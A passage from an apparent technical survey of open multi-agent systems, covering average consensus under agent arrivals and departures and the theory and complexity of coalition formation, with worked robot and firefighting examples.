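- The number of agents never falls below β² times its previous value in one step, where β is greater than γ.

Under these conditions, the error e obeys

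eₖ₊₁ ≤ (γ/β)eₖ + B + H

where k is the step. Each step removes part of the old error and adds at most B + H. The two effects balance at the *stability radius*:

R = (B + H) / (1 − γ/β)

An error that starts below R never exceeds it, and a larger one shrinks towards it. Suppose γ is 0.8 and B + H is 1. If the team never shrinks, R is 5. If it can lose 19% of its members in one step, β is 0.9 and R rises to 9. If it can lose 36%, β equals γ and the theorem gives no bound on the error. Losing many agents at once can raise the team's average error, because the agents that leave may be the accurate ones.

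Plain gossip fails the first condition. If every robot's value is 3 too high, averaging leaves it 3 too high, so γ would have to be 1. This is why the two robots in the example never recover.

### The disagreement that turnover leaves behind

The stability radius describes the worst case. Hendrickx and Martin instead calculate the average behavior when agents gossip and membership changes at random. In their main case, the number of agents, n, is constant. Each event is either the replacement of an agent, with probability p, or a gossip exchange between two randomly chosen agents. Each newcomer starts with a random value with variance σ².

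A gossip exchange reduces the expected variance among the agents by a fraction 1/n, and newcomers push it back up. In the long run it settles at

σ² × 2p(n − 1) / (p + 2n − 1)

which is close to pσ² in a large system. With 25 agents and one replacement in every 20 events, the variance that remains is 0.049σ². The typical disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, is then about 22% of the spread in newcomers' values, however long the system runs.

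Hendrickx and Martin also consider a system that agents keep joining and never leave. If five exchanges take place between arrivals on average, the variance approaches σ²/6. It would be about 25 times smaller if all the agents had been there from the start and made the same number of exchanges. The disagreement disappears only if the number of exchanges between arrivals keeps growing, as happens, for example, when newcomers arrive at a steady rate while a growing population gossips more and more. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (2020) extends the analysis to other systems whose size varies.

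These figures measure how much the agents disagree, not how wrong they are. After the robot with 12 units leaves, the other two agree perfectly but are both wrong by 3.

### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, ask how small any algorithm could make the error, measured against the average value of the agents currently present. They again assume that a newcomer immediately replaces each agent that leaves. The agents have unlimited memory and can pass on everything they know. They also know how many agents there are, how often replacements happen and how newcomers' values are distributed.

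Even then, what agents know about each other goes out of date. Suppose newcomers' values average zero, and robot 1 last heard that robot 2's value was 10. If there is a 0.9 chance that robot 2 is still there, robot 1's best guess is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the chance is q, the expected squared error of the best guess is (1 − q²)σ², where σ² is the variance of the agents' values. With q = 0.9, this is 0.19σ². The error in the estimated average combines such errors for all the other agents.

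In the most generous case they consider, each update tells an agent everyone's current value, and newcomers inherit the memory of the agents they replace. With N agents, the long-run mean squared error is still at least

σ² × (N − 1)/N² × 1/(1 + ρ/2)

where ρ is the average number of updates an agent receives before it leaves. With ten agents and ten updates each, this is 0.015σ². It approaches zero only as ρ grows without limit, so what matters is how fast agents communicate relative to how fast they leave. A second bound, for agents that can only talk in pairs, is higher.

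In simulations, gossip had a much larger error than either bound. The bounds fall as the system grows, but gossip's error barely changed with size. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx suggest that knowing the number of agents may explain this difference. Knowing the newcomers' average value must also matter a lot. In a large system where each agent gossips ten times before leaving, Hendrickx and Martin's formula gives a variance of about 0.17σ². In a system of 100 agents, an agent that ignored the others and always answered with the newcomers' average would have an expected squared error of only 0.01σ². Agents that don't know this average may therefore be unable to get near the bounds.

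### Tracking the inputs of whoever is present

One remedy is for each agent to keep using its own input after averaging begins. A standard way to do this is to add any change in an agent's input to its current value, and *AC-DC* (2026) does so for teams of searching robots. This keeps the total correct when inputs change but not when an agent leaves. If the first robot's input rises from 2 to 5 after the departure, its value rises from 6 to 9, and the pair settles on 7.5. The true average is 4.5, so the answer is still 3 too high. Franceschelli and Frasca warn that such errors accumulate as membership changes.

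Their alternative, *Open Proportional Dynamic Consensus*, pulls each agent's value x a little towards its own input u at every step, as well as towards its neighbours' values:

x ← x − α(x − u) − ε × (sum of x − x′ over the neighbours)

Here x′ is a neighbour's value, and α and ε set the strength of the two pulls. A newcomer starts with x equal to its own input. An agent doesn't have to do anything before it leaves, so the method also works if a fire destroys a robot without warning.

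In the example, let α be 0.1 and ε be 0.25. Both robots hold 6 after the departure, so only their own inputs change their values on the first step. The robot with input 2 moves to 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.6, and the one with input 4 moves to 5.8. Their average is now 5.7, and its distance from the true average of 3 shrinks by 10% per step. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the original error remains.

The robots never agree exactly, because their own inputs keep them apart. They settle at about 2.83 and 3.17. Lowering α to 0.01 would bring them to 2.98 and 3.02, but they would need about 230 steps to remove 90% of the old error. The stability theorem would also cover less turnover, with the maximum net loss in one step falling from just under 19% of the agents when α is 0.1 to just under 2% when α is 0.01.

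Franceschelli and Frasca simulated a network that began with 200 agents, whose inputs all lay between 0 and 1. The error fell and then stayed bounded as agents joined and left. Their theorem gave a stability radius of 17.4, which they call conservative. That radius is too large to be useful here, since an agent that always answered 0.5 could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

### Settling up before leaving

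The other remedy removes the surplus as the agent leaves. In *Average Consensus over Directed Networks in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Acknowledgement Feedback* (Makridis, Grammenos and colleagues, 2024), each leaving agent hands over its current value minus the value it joined with. In the example, the third robot splits 6 − 12 = −6 equally between the other two, whose values drop at once from 6 to 3.

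The OpenRC algorithm is designed for one-way links, where a robot may send to a neighbour without hearing from it. An agent that receives from many others would then build up too large a value. To correct for this, each agent also keeps a weight that starts at 1, and it passes on shares of its value and weight together. Its estimate is the value divided by the weight. When an agent leaves, it makes a final correction to account for both its value and its weight.

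Makridis and colleagues prove that the total value held by the agents present always equals the total they brought. Agents that stay only move value around, a newcomer adds what it brings, and a departing agent removes exactly what it brought. Once the membership stops changing, the estimates approach the true average. The proof requires the network at each step to have a path from every agent to every other, either directly or through intermediaries. Agents also need one-bit acknowledgements to know which neighbours are staying.

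### A finite-time algorithm and the network it needs

OpenRC gets closer and closer to the average but may never reach it exactly. *Distributed Quantized Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems with Dynamic Communication Links* (Hu, Johansson and Rikos, December 2025) presents a method that finishes in finite time. The agents send only whole numbers, which saves bandwidth, and end up with the average rounded up or down.

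Each agent starts with two tokens, each worth its input, and records the total value and number of the tokens it holds. At each step it divides the total value among its tokens as evenly as whole numbers allow, keeps one token and sends each of the others to a randomly chosen neighbour or back to itself. A leaving agent subtracts the value and number of its two original tokens from its totals and sends the result to one neighbour that is staying. The table traces the example, listing each agent's total value and then its number of tokens.

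| Stage | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2 | 8, 2 | 24, 2 | 36, 6 |
| All agree on 6 | 12, 2 | 12, 2 | 12, 2 | 36, 6 |
| Robot 3 sends −12, 0 to robot 1 and leaves | 0, 2 | 12, 2 | – | 12, 4 |
| Robots 1 and 2 exchange a token | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | – | 12, 4 |

Both robots now hold 6 ÷ 2 = 3. But if the departing robot has only one token, it sends a count of −1, which can leave its neighbour with no tokens and no estimate until another token arrives.

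The method needs four things from the network:

- Each agent knows which of the neighbours it can send to will still be there at the next step.
- Every leaver has at least one such neighbour. Otherwise, whatever it holds is lost.
- The membership eventually stops changing.
- After that, the links that appear over each period of bounded length together connect every agent to every other, even if the network is never fully connected at any one moment.

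The last condition is weaker than OpenRC's. In a simulation with 100 agents at the start and up to 150 in all, the error fluctuated while agents came and went, then fell to zero in both quiet periods. *Distributed Coordination Algorithms with Efficient Communication for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Johansson and Rikos, 2026) leaves the question of how long the "finite time" is to future work, and the algorithm gives a robot no signal that the answer is final.

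The 2026 paper adds a version for groups whose members never stop joining and leaving. It reaches an exact average, but of the inputs of everyone who has ever taken part, not just current participants, so in the example 6 remains correct after the third robot leaves. That may suit sensors that estimate the average temperature of a forest, but not robots that need to know how much suppressant is available now. The average settles only because the list of possible participants is finite, so eventually everyone who will ever join has done so.

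### No forecasts, but a need for honest goodbyes

The wildfire planners needed to predict when their neighbours would leave. Agents that are averaging don't need this forecast, because they correct the total when an agent leaves. In the handover methods, however, an agent must know that it is about to leave. In another version from 2026, Hu and colleagues allow for agents that take several steps to process a message. An agent must then know further ahead that it may leave, so that it can warn its neighbours to stop sending. A robot can predict when its own tank will be empty more easily than it can predict this for another robot, but it cannot hand anything over if it is destroyed without warning, for example by a falling tree.

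Averaging also solves a smaller problem than planning does. A robot that knows the team has an average of 3 units per robot still does not know which fire to fight or whether its neighbours will stay long enough to help.

The guarantees also assume that every agent follows the protocol. *Stability of Open Multi-agent Systems over Dynamic Signed Digraphs* (Sekercioglu, Fontan and Dimarogonas, 2026) allows some links to be antagonistic. The agents may then settle into two opposing camps instead of agreeing on one value, but they still follow known rules. An agent that lies for its own advantage does not. If the third robot falsely reports on leaving that it had brought 30 units, it hands over 6 − 30 = −24, and the other two settle on −6. With proportional tracking, the effect of a false value fades after the lying agent leaves, but here it stays in the total permanently. *Resilient Average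 Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) addresses agents that break the rules, but in a network with a fixed set of members. In an open network, a lying agent may leave before the others can check its figures.

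## Why it is hard to predict which coalitions will form

Averaging works because every agent follows the same protocol, but agents with their own interests choose whom to work with. Most cooperative game theory assumes a fixed set of such agents who know everything relevant about one another, and even under these assumptions it often gives no definite prediction of which coalitions will form.

### What a group can earn and how to share it

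Models of coalition formation usually start with a *characteristic function*, v, which gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S can earn by itself. Suppose a landowner will pay 12 to have a fire put out, which takes a helicopter and a ground crew. One helicopter, H, and two crews, 1 and 2, are available, each with a different owner. Then v is 12 for any coalition that contains H and at least one crew, and 0 for any other coalition.

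The *core* is the set of ways to share the total that no group could improve on by leaving. The payments x must add up to v(N), where N is the set of all the agents, and satisfy

(sum of xᵢ over the members i of S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In the example, H and crew 1 can earn 12 without crew 2, so they must receive at least 12 between them, which leaves nothing for crew 2. By the same argument, crew 1 gets nothing. The core therefore contains only one outcome, in which H takes all 12.

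The *Shapley value* measures what each agent contributes. If the agents join one at a time and each receives the amount by which it raises the group's earnings, an agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. H raises earnings by 12 unless it comes first, so it receives 12 in four of the six orders and its Shapley value is 8. Crew 1 receives 12 only in the order H, 1, 2, so its value is 2. Crew 2's value is also 2.

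These shares of 8, 2 and 2 are fair in that they reward contributions, but they are not stable, because H and crew 1 receive 10 between them and could earn 12 by dropping crew 2. The core outcome avoids this instability, but it is hardly fair, since H cannot do the job alone.

Neither has to happen. The crews could agree to work only if both are paid, bargain jointly with H, and end up with 3 each. H could then try to break their agreement by offering one crew 4. Whether that works depends on whether the crews can make their agreement binding, and the characteristic function does not include that information.

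Crew 2 adds nothing to the total, but its arrival changes which splits are stable. If H and crew 1 were the only agents, every split of the 12 between them would be in the core. Once crew 2 arrives, crew 1 gets zero in any split in the core.

The Shapley value is also calculated for a group that is already fixed. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* that methods using it to divide credit among language-model agents assume a single coalition of all the agents and compute shares within it, so they do not address which coalitions should form.

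### A prize that any two of three can claim

In some games the core is empty. Suppose any two of three agents, or all three together, can claim a prize of 12, and one agent alone gets nothing. Agents 1 and 2 agree to take 6 each. Agent 3, who has nothing, offers agent 1 a share of 7 and keeps 5. Agent 2, now left out, offers agent 3 an even split. Agent 1 can then offer agent 2 a share of 7, and so on without end.

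No split of the prize would stop this. A split in the core would have to give each of the three pairs at least 12. These requirements add up to 36 and count every agent twice, so the three agents would need at least 18 in total, but the prize is only 12.

The Shapley value is still well defined and gives each agent 4, so there is a clear fair division even though no division is stable. Two agents will probably end up sharing the prize, but the theory gives no reason to expect one pair rather than another.

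### Choosing companions instead of dividing money

In a *hedonic game*, the agents have no money to divide. Each one ranks the coalitions it could belong to, and cares only about who is in its own coalition. The outcome is a coalition structure. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, calls a structure *core stable* if no group of agents *blocks* it. A group blocks a structure if every member would rather be in that group than in its present coalition. A single agent counts as a group, so nobody in a core-stable structure would rather be alone.

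*Nash stability* concerns only moves by single agents. A structure is Nash stable if no agent would rather be alone or join another existing coalition, whether or not that coalition's members want the agent to join. Guo and colleagues note that neither kind of stability guarantees the other.

For example, suppose it takes three robots to put out a fire. Each robot prefers being in a group of three to being alone, and being alone to being in a pair, because a pair wastes its suppressant. If all three are alone, no robot gains by joining just one other, so the structure is Nash stable. But it is not core stable, because all three would gain by forming a group together.

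The reverse happens when a weak robot wants to join a strong one that prefers to work alone. Keeping them apart is core stable, since the strong robot would not agree to form a pair. But no structure is Nash stable, because the weak robot joins the strong one whenever they are apart, and the strong one leaves whenever they are together.

Whether core or Nash stability is the better predictor depends on which moves are allowed, so an observer who does not know the allowed moves cannot tell which structures will last. Core stability suits agents that can plan to leave together, and Nash stability suits agents that can join a group uninvited. Under *individual stability*, no agent can gain by moving to another group without making a member of that group worse off. *Contractual* versions consider only moves that also leave the members of the old group no worse off. *Stability in Random Hedonic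 Games* (2024) uses several of these variations.

### More than one stable outcome

Agents' preferences alone may give no reason to expect one coalition structure over another, because more than one can be core stable. Suppose that helicopters A and B must each pair up with one of two crews. A prefers crew 1 and B prefers crew 2, but crew 1 prefers B and crew 2 prefers A. Pairing A with 1 and B with 2 is core stable because both helicopters have their first choice, so neither will move. The opposite pairing is also core stable, because it gives both crews their first choice.

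Larger groups can have more stable outcomes. Woeginger describes a case with four agents on each side in which 5 of the 24 possible matchings are stable. A simple procedure for re-pairing dissatisfied agents cycles forever if it starts from 16 of the other 19, so agents may never reach a stable matching even when one exists.

We can sometimes predict which agents will be left without a partner, even if we cannot predict who will work with whom. If agents on two sides each rank those on the other side without ties, and can refuse some of them, every stable matching leaves the same agents without a partner.

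### When a coalition's worth depends on outsiders

A characteristic function gives each coalition one value, regardless of how the other agents are grouped. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) contrasts this with *partition function games*, in which a coalition's value also depends on which other coalitions form.

For example, suppose three competing companies offer identical rides that cost nothing to provide, and the price of each ride is 12 minus the total number offered. Each company chooses how many rides to offer, and companies that merge act as one. The standard model of such competition gives these profits.

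| Grouping | Profit of each coalition | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 9, 9 and 9 | 9 |
| Two merged, one outside | 16 for the pair, 16 for the outsider | 8 in the pair, 16 outside |
| All merged | 36 | 12 |

Whether a company will leave the three-way merger depends on how far ahead it looks, as well as on profits. It earns 12 in the merger. By leaving, it would earn 16 if the other two stayed together, but only 9 if they separated. They would have a reason to separate, because each would earn 8 in the pair and 9 alone. A company that takes the others' grouping as given will therefore leave, while one that anticipates their separation will stay.

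In wildfire fighting, too, a team's results depend on what others do. A team that protects one side of a valley achieves less if nobody fights the fire on the other side and it spreads across.

### Abilities that agents cannot see

Agents choose partners based on what they believe about them. Suppose a robot earns 5 alone, 8 with a skilled partner and 2 with an unskilled one. If it believes a stranger is skilled with probability p, it expects to earn 8p + 2(1 − p) by joining the stranger, so it should join if p is above one half.

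With p at 0.4, the robot turns the stranger away, even if the stranger is skilled and both would have gained. With p at 0.6, it may join an unskilled stranger and end up worse off. An observer who knew every robot's true abilities would be wrong about both cases. Asking the stranger may not help, since an unskilled stranger that gains from the partnership has the same reason to call itself skilled as a skilled one.

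*Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) treats both the value and the availability of coalitions as random. This model suits a planner who has to group agents before knowing who will turn up, but predicting what self-interested agents will do also requires knowing what each agent believes.

### Finding the best structure

Even if all the values are public, the prediction may take too long to compute. A central planner would want the coalition structure with the highest total value, and finding it is known as *coalition structure generation*. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. NP is the large class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly.

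A standard exact method works upwards from small coalitions. For each coalition, it checks whether splitting it into two groups would increase its members' total value, using the best values already found for those groups. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives the running time as proportional to 3ⁿ for n agents, because each agent can be in the first group, in the second, or outside the coalition. Twenty agents take about 3.5 billion steps and thirty take about 206 trillion.

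Some of this work is unnecessary. With four agents, for instance, a search that splits only coalitions of sizes 4 and 2 still covers every structure. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the sizes automatically and beats the fastest earlier methods on several kinds of test problem. For large numbers of agents, the paper describes heuristics, which do not guarantee the best structure, as the only practical option.

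Finding a merely good coalition structure is still hard if coalitions can have any value. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* proves that, for n agents, no method can guarantee any fraction of the best total without examining at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures. This is because a coalition the method has not examined might be worth more than all the others together.

Ten agents can form 115,975 different coalition structures. Only 512 of these have one or two coalitions, but together they contain every possible coalition. If no coalition has a negative value, the best of these 512 structures is worth at least a tenth of the optimum. This is because the optimal structure has at most ten coalitions, so its most valuable coalition is worth at least a tenth of the total, and that coalition appears in one of the 512.

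Restricting who can work together may make the problem easier. *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (Voice, Polukarov and Jennings, 2014) allows only coalitions whose members form a connected network, as robots with short-range radios might. The problem is still NP-complete in general. But if the network is close enough to a tree, and agents without a direct link do not affect each other's contributions, solution time grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

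### Deciding whether anything is stable

Predicting what self-interested agents will do requires finding a stable coalition structure, which need not be the most valuable one. The main results concern *additive* hedonic games, where an agent judges a group by adding up the values it gives the other members. The coalitional affinity game that Wang and colleagues used is an example.

| Question | Difficulty |
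|---|---|
| Does an additive game have a Nash-stable structure? | NP-complete |
| Is a given structure core stable in an additive game? | coNP-complete |
| Does an additive game have a core-stable structure? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a core-stable structure exist if agents care only about group size? | NP-complete |
| Does a stable pairing exist if any two agents can pair up? | Quick to decide without ties, NP-complete with ties |

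The class coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is easy to check. One blocking group is enough to show that a structure is not core stable, but showing that it is stable means ruling out every possible group. Thirty agents can form more than a billion groups but have at most 900 moves by a single agent, so Nash stability is easier to check.

Finding a core-stable structure combines two searches, one for a structure and one for groups that might block it. This puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) shows that it remains as hard as any problem in that class even when values are symmetric and most pairs of agents are indifferent to each other. According to the paper, Nash stability should be manageable in many practical cases, since its NP-completeness describes the worst case.

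Checking whether one coalition structure is stable can be hard even in a very simple network. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, prove this for games in which every relationship involves at least one of two central agents. In their construction, each possible recruit has a whole number. One central agent gains roughly that amount when the recruit joins, and the other loses it. The two will leave their present partners only if their recruits' numbers add up to exactly half the total for all possible recruits. Finding a blocking group therefore means splitting a list of numbers into two sets with equal sums, which is hard if the numbers can be very large.

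If only groups of up to three agents can break away, checking whether a structure is stable becomes easy, because fifty agents form only 20,875 such groups. But deciding whether any structure is stable against these groups is still NP-complete. Agents facing a problem this hard may settle in an unstable structure simply because nobody has found the group that would gain by leaving.

### What the 2026 refutation changes

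Some more detailed results relied on the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH), which stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model discovered.

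The results in the table show that a fast method for the coalition problem would make every problem in NP easy, so they depend on the assumption that P and NP differ, not on ETH. Whether P and NP differ is still an open question. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the hundreds of AI proofs OpenAI released earlier the same month brought it no closer to an answer. The requirement to examine 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures holds whether or not P and NP differ.

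Two results about *treewidth*, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree, do lose their support. Hanaka and colleagues gave an algorithm for core stability whose running time grows double-exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ᵗ, where t combines the treewidth and the largest number of relationships any agent has. They used ETH to argue that no algorithm could avoid double-exponential growth in the treewidth. *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (2022) used ETH in the same way to set a limit on algorithms for Nash stability.

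Faster algorithms may now be possible, but the refutation does not include them. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, and that the new algorithm brings no improvement for Subset Sum, a general version of the equal-halves problem above. The algorithm is not useful in practice for 3-SAT either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

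### A third agent joins a stable pair

So far the set of agents has been fixed. An arrival can destroy stability even if everyone knows everything and the calculation is trivial.

Suppose that agents a and b are alone in the system and each would rather work with the other than alone. The pair ab is core stable, and it is the only structure that is. Then c joins, and the preferences, which come from an example in Woeginger's survey, are as follows:

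- a ranks ab first, then ac, then being alone, then the group of three.
- b ranks bc first, then ab, then being alone, then the group of three.
- c ranks ac first, then bc, then being alone, then the group of three.

At least one group blocks each of the five possible coalition structures.

| Structure | Blocking group | Why its members would leave |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | a | a would rather be alone (so would b and c) |
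| a and b together, c alone | b and c | b prefers c to a, and c prefers b to being alone |
| a and c together, b alone | a and b | a prefers b to c, and b prefers a to being alone |
| b and c together, a alone | a and c | c prefers a to b, and a prefers c to being alone |
| All alone | a and b | Both prefer the pair to being alone |

No structure is core stable. If a and b start as a pair and c starts alone, b leaves a for c, c leaves b for a, and a leaves c for b, which restores the original pair. No structure is Nash stable either, because in each one a single agent can gain by moving alone.

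Agents a and b each still prefer the pair to being alone, but a forecast based on how they behaved before the new agent arrived would be wrong.

If agents needed their partner's consent to leave, a would refuse to let b go, and the original pair would stay together. But the pairs ac and bc would also be stable, so the prediction would depend on which pair had formed first.

Another arrival can also restore stability. Suppose d joins and wants to work only with a, and a now prefers d to everyone else. All other new groups are worse for their members than being alone. The structure with ad and bc is then core stable, because only c would like to change partners, and a, whom c prefers, will not leave d. *Control in Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates* (2025) studies the design problem of whether adding or removing a limited number of agents can make a stable matching possible.

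### Restrictions that restore stability, and whether they survive an arrival

Researchers have found several restrictions on agents' preferences that guarantee that a stable coalition structure exists. The guarantee still holds after a new agent joins if the enlarged group satisfies the same restriction.

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What an arrival must not change |
|---|---|---|
| All agents rank coalitions by the same score | A core-stable structure | Everyone must still agree on the scores, including those of new coalitions |
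| Agents want as many friends as possible, then as few enemies | A core-stable structure | Everyone must still judge groups in this way |
| Agents care first about their favourite member, then prefer smaller groups, with no ties | A core-stable structure | Everyone must still judge groups in this way |
| Agents belong to two sides, and each pairs with one agent from the other side | A stable matching | The newcomer must belong to one side only |
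| Preferences are additive and symmetric | A Nash-stable structure, but not always a core-stable one | The newcomer must value each agent exactly as much as that agent values it |

When agents rank coalitions by a common score, we can find a stable structure by forming the highest-scoring coalition, removing its members and repeating. Nobody in the first coalition can do better elsewhere, so none of them has a reason to leave. In the arrival example, a and b have a common score while they are alone, but not after c arrives. The score would have to rank bc above ab to match b's preferences, ac above bc to match c's, and ab above ac to match a's, which is impossible.

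The third restriction shows that a cycle of favourites does not by itself cause instability. Suppose again that a likes b best, b likes c best and c likes a best, but now each cares most about being with its favourite. The group of three gives each agent its favourite and is core stable. In the arrival example, the agents' dislike of groups of three rules out this solution.

Two-sided matching also depends on agents dividing into two sides. If the sides are helicopters and ground crews, a newcomer that can pair with either ends that division, and so can a third kind of agent. Woeginger gives a case in which each team needs one agent of each of three kinds, and no stable arrangement exists even with only two agents of each kind.

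When preferences are symmetric, every move that benefits the mover raises the total value of the structure by twice the mover's gain. The total cannot rise forever, so the moves must eventually stop at a stable structure. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) finds that stable structures also always exist when each agent has a position on a line and prefers groups whose members are close to its own position. This result covers agents that switch groups one at a time or trade places, but not larger groups that leave together.

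Even when an arrival leaves the guarantee intact, it can overturn the existing coalitions. Suppose four agents share a common score for each coalition. The pair ab scores 5, bc scores 4.5 and cd scores 4, while an agent alone scores 1 and every other group scores 0. The stable structure is ab and cd. Agent e then joins, and the pair ae scores 6. Now a leaves b for e, b takes c from d, and d is left alone, so every agent's coalition has changed. We could have predicted this if we had known the score of ae in advance, but we usually don't know such scores for a stranger.

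A fire service that programs all its robots can give new ones preferences that satisfy one of these restrictions. A system that admits agents programmed by others can't control their preferences, so stability proved for its current members may not hold after another agent joins.

Departures are easier in one respect. The remaining agents still satisfy any restriction in the table that the full group satisfied, so a stable structure still exists, though it may not be the one they are in. Igarashi, Ota and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games*, look for structures that stay stable without regrouping, and find that losing one agent can destroy some kinds of stability. For games in which friendship is mutual and agents want as many friends as possible, they give an efficient way to decide whether there is a structure that would remain Nash stable however many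 agents left.

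## How coalitions form as agents arrive, leave and learn about one another

To show how agents reach a stable coalition structure, or what they do if none exists, we need a model of their moves over time, not just a list of stable structures. *Coalition formation as a dynamic process* (Konishi and Ray, 2003) provides one in which agents can regroup in every period and look ahead to what the others will do next.

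### Agents that look ahead

In this model, a *state* is a coalition structure together with what each agent earns in it. An agreement binds its members for one period. After that, a group can move to any state within its power, for example by walking out of a larger coalition. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the agents move from state x to state y. If agent i earns uᵢ(x) per period in state x, the long-run value of that state to it is

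vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + γ × (sum of p(x, y)vᵢ(y) over all states y)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0, agents care only about the current period and break away for immediate gains, as in the definition of the core.

The probabilities form an equilibrium if agents who expect them would choose moves that match them. In equilibrium, a group moves only if the move leaves no member worse off in the long run and the group has no other move that every member would prefer. If some group could make all its members better off by moving, the agents must leave their current state. Konishi and Ray prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the number of states is finite.

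In one of their examples, four agents earn the following amounts per period. Any coalition not in the table earns nothing.

| Coalition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | – | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | – | – | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| 2 and 4 | – | 2 | – | 3 |
| Any agent alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only structure in the core pairs agent 1 with agent 4 and leaves agents 2 and 3 alone. The group of four is not in the core, because agents 2, 3 and 4 would all earn more without agent 1.

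Foresight can reverse both results. Suppose γ is 0.9. Staying with agent 4 forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to agent 1. If agent 1 leaves, all four agents are alone for a period, and each then gains by joining a group of four. Leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 37, so agent 1 leaves.

The group of four then lasts. If agents 2, 3 and 4 broke away, agent 3 would leave them to join agent 1, and agent 2 would be left with agent 4. Agent 2 would earn 4 for one period and 2 in each period after that, which is worth 22. Staying in the group of four is worth 30, so agent 2 won't break away.

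However, the same game has another equilibrium. Konishi and Ray prove that if agents are patient enough, there can be an equilibrium in which every path ends at a structure like the pair of 1 and 4. Everyone then expects the two to pair up again after any break, so agent 1 gains nothing by leaving. To predict the outcome, an observer must know what the agents expect of one another as well as what they can earn.

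The set of agents is fixed in this model, but a risk of departure could change agent 1's choice. By leaving agent 4, agent 1 gives up 2 now to gain 1 in every later period, which is worthwhile only if γ is at least 2/3. If agent 1 also had a 30% chance of leaving the system for good after each period, its effective discount factor would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is below 2/3, so it would stay with agent 4.

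### Partnerships that end because agents expect them to

Konishi and Ray also describe two agents who each earn 1 per period while they cooperate. If one quits first, the quitter loses 1 and the other loses 5, after which both earn 0. Suppose both expect one of them to quit next, and each is equally likely to be the one. Staying is then worth 1 − γ(1 + 5)/2 = 1 − 3γ, or −1.7 if γ is 0.9, while quitting first is worth −1. Each therefore prefers to quit first, and the partnership ends even though neither agent can earn as much any other way.

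Even when no structure is stable, the model can still be used to predict how long a coalition will last. For example, three agents might be caught in a cycle of desertions like the one in the previous section. In each pair, one partner earns 1 and the other earns a smaller amount, a. The partner earning a could earn 1 by deserting to the third agent, who has nothing.

In the only equilibrium that treats the three agents alike, pairs break up every period if a is at most 1/(1 + γ). Otherwise a pair breaks up with probability

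(1 − a)(1 − γ) / (γ(2a − 1))

in each period. If γ is 0.9 and a is 0.5, no pair lasts more than one period. If a is 0.8, the probability is 0.037 and a pair lasts 27 periods on average. Deserting gains an agent little in that case, and it may later be left with nothing.

These agents never settle, partly because the model lets them respond only to the current state. *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011) shows that if moves can also depend on earlier events, there is a predictable process that does settle.

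Whether agents stay after making a deal can also affect which coalitions form. In *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998), players who keep bargaining after they carry out an agreement always end up in one coalition of everyone, but players who must leave the game at that point may not.

### Learning which partners are good

Konishi and Ray's agents know what every coalition would earn, but the agents in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) have to learn this by working together. Each agent has a private type that reflects its ability, and the others hold beliefs about that type. In every round, the agents negotiate coalitions, agree on a task and how to divide the reward, and see the result of their own coalition's task.

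For example, a skilled carpenter needs an electrician. An ambitious project earns 1,000 if it succeeds and a moderate one earns 500, but the chance of success depends on the electrician.

| Electrician | Ambitious project | Moderate project |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The carpenter believes that electrician A is good, medium or bad with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For electrician B, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An ambitious project is worth 540 with A and 430 with B, so the carpenter starts with A. If the project fails, the carpenter uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for A to about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. The best project with A is now a moderate one worth 391. The carpenter has learned nothing about B, because agents see only the results of their own coalitions, so the ambitious project with B is still worth 430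 and the carpenter does better by switching to B.

A project also produces information that the carpenter can use later. The long-run value of an agreement is therefore

(expected share of the reward) + γ × (expected value of the carpenter's updated beliefs)

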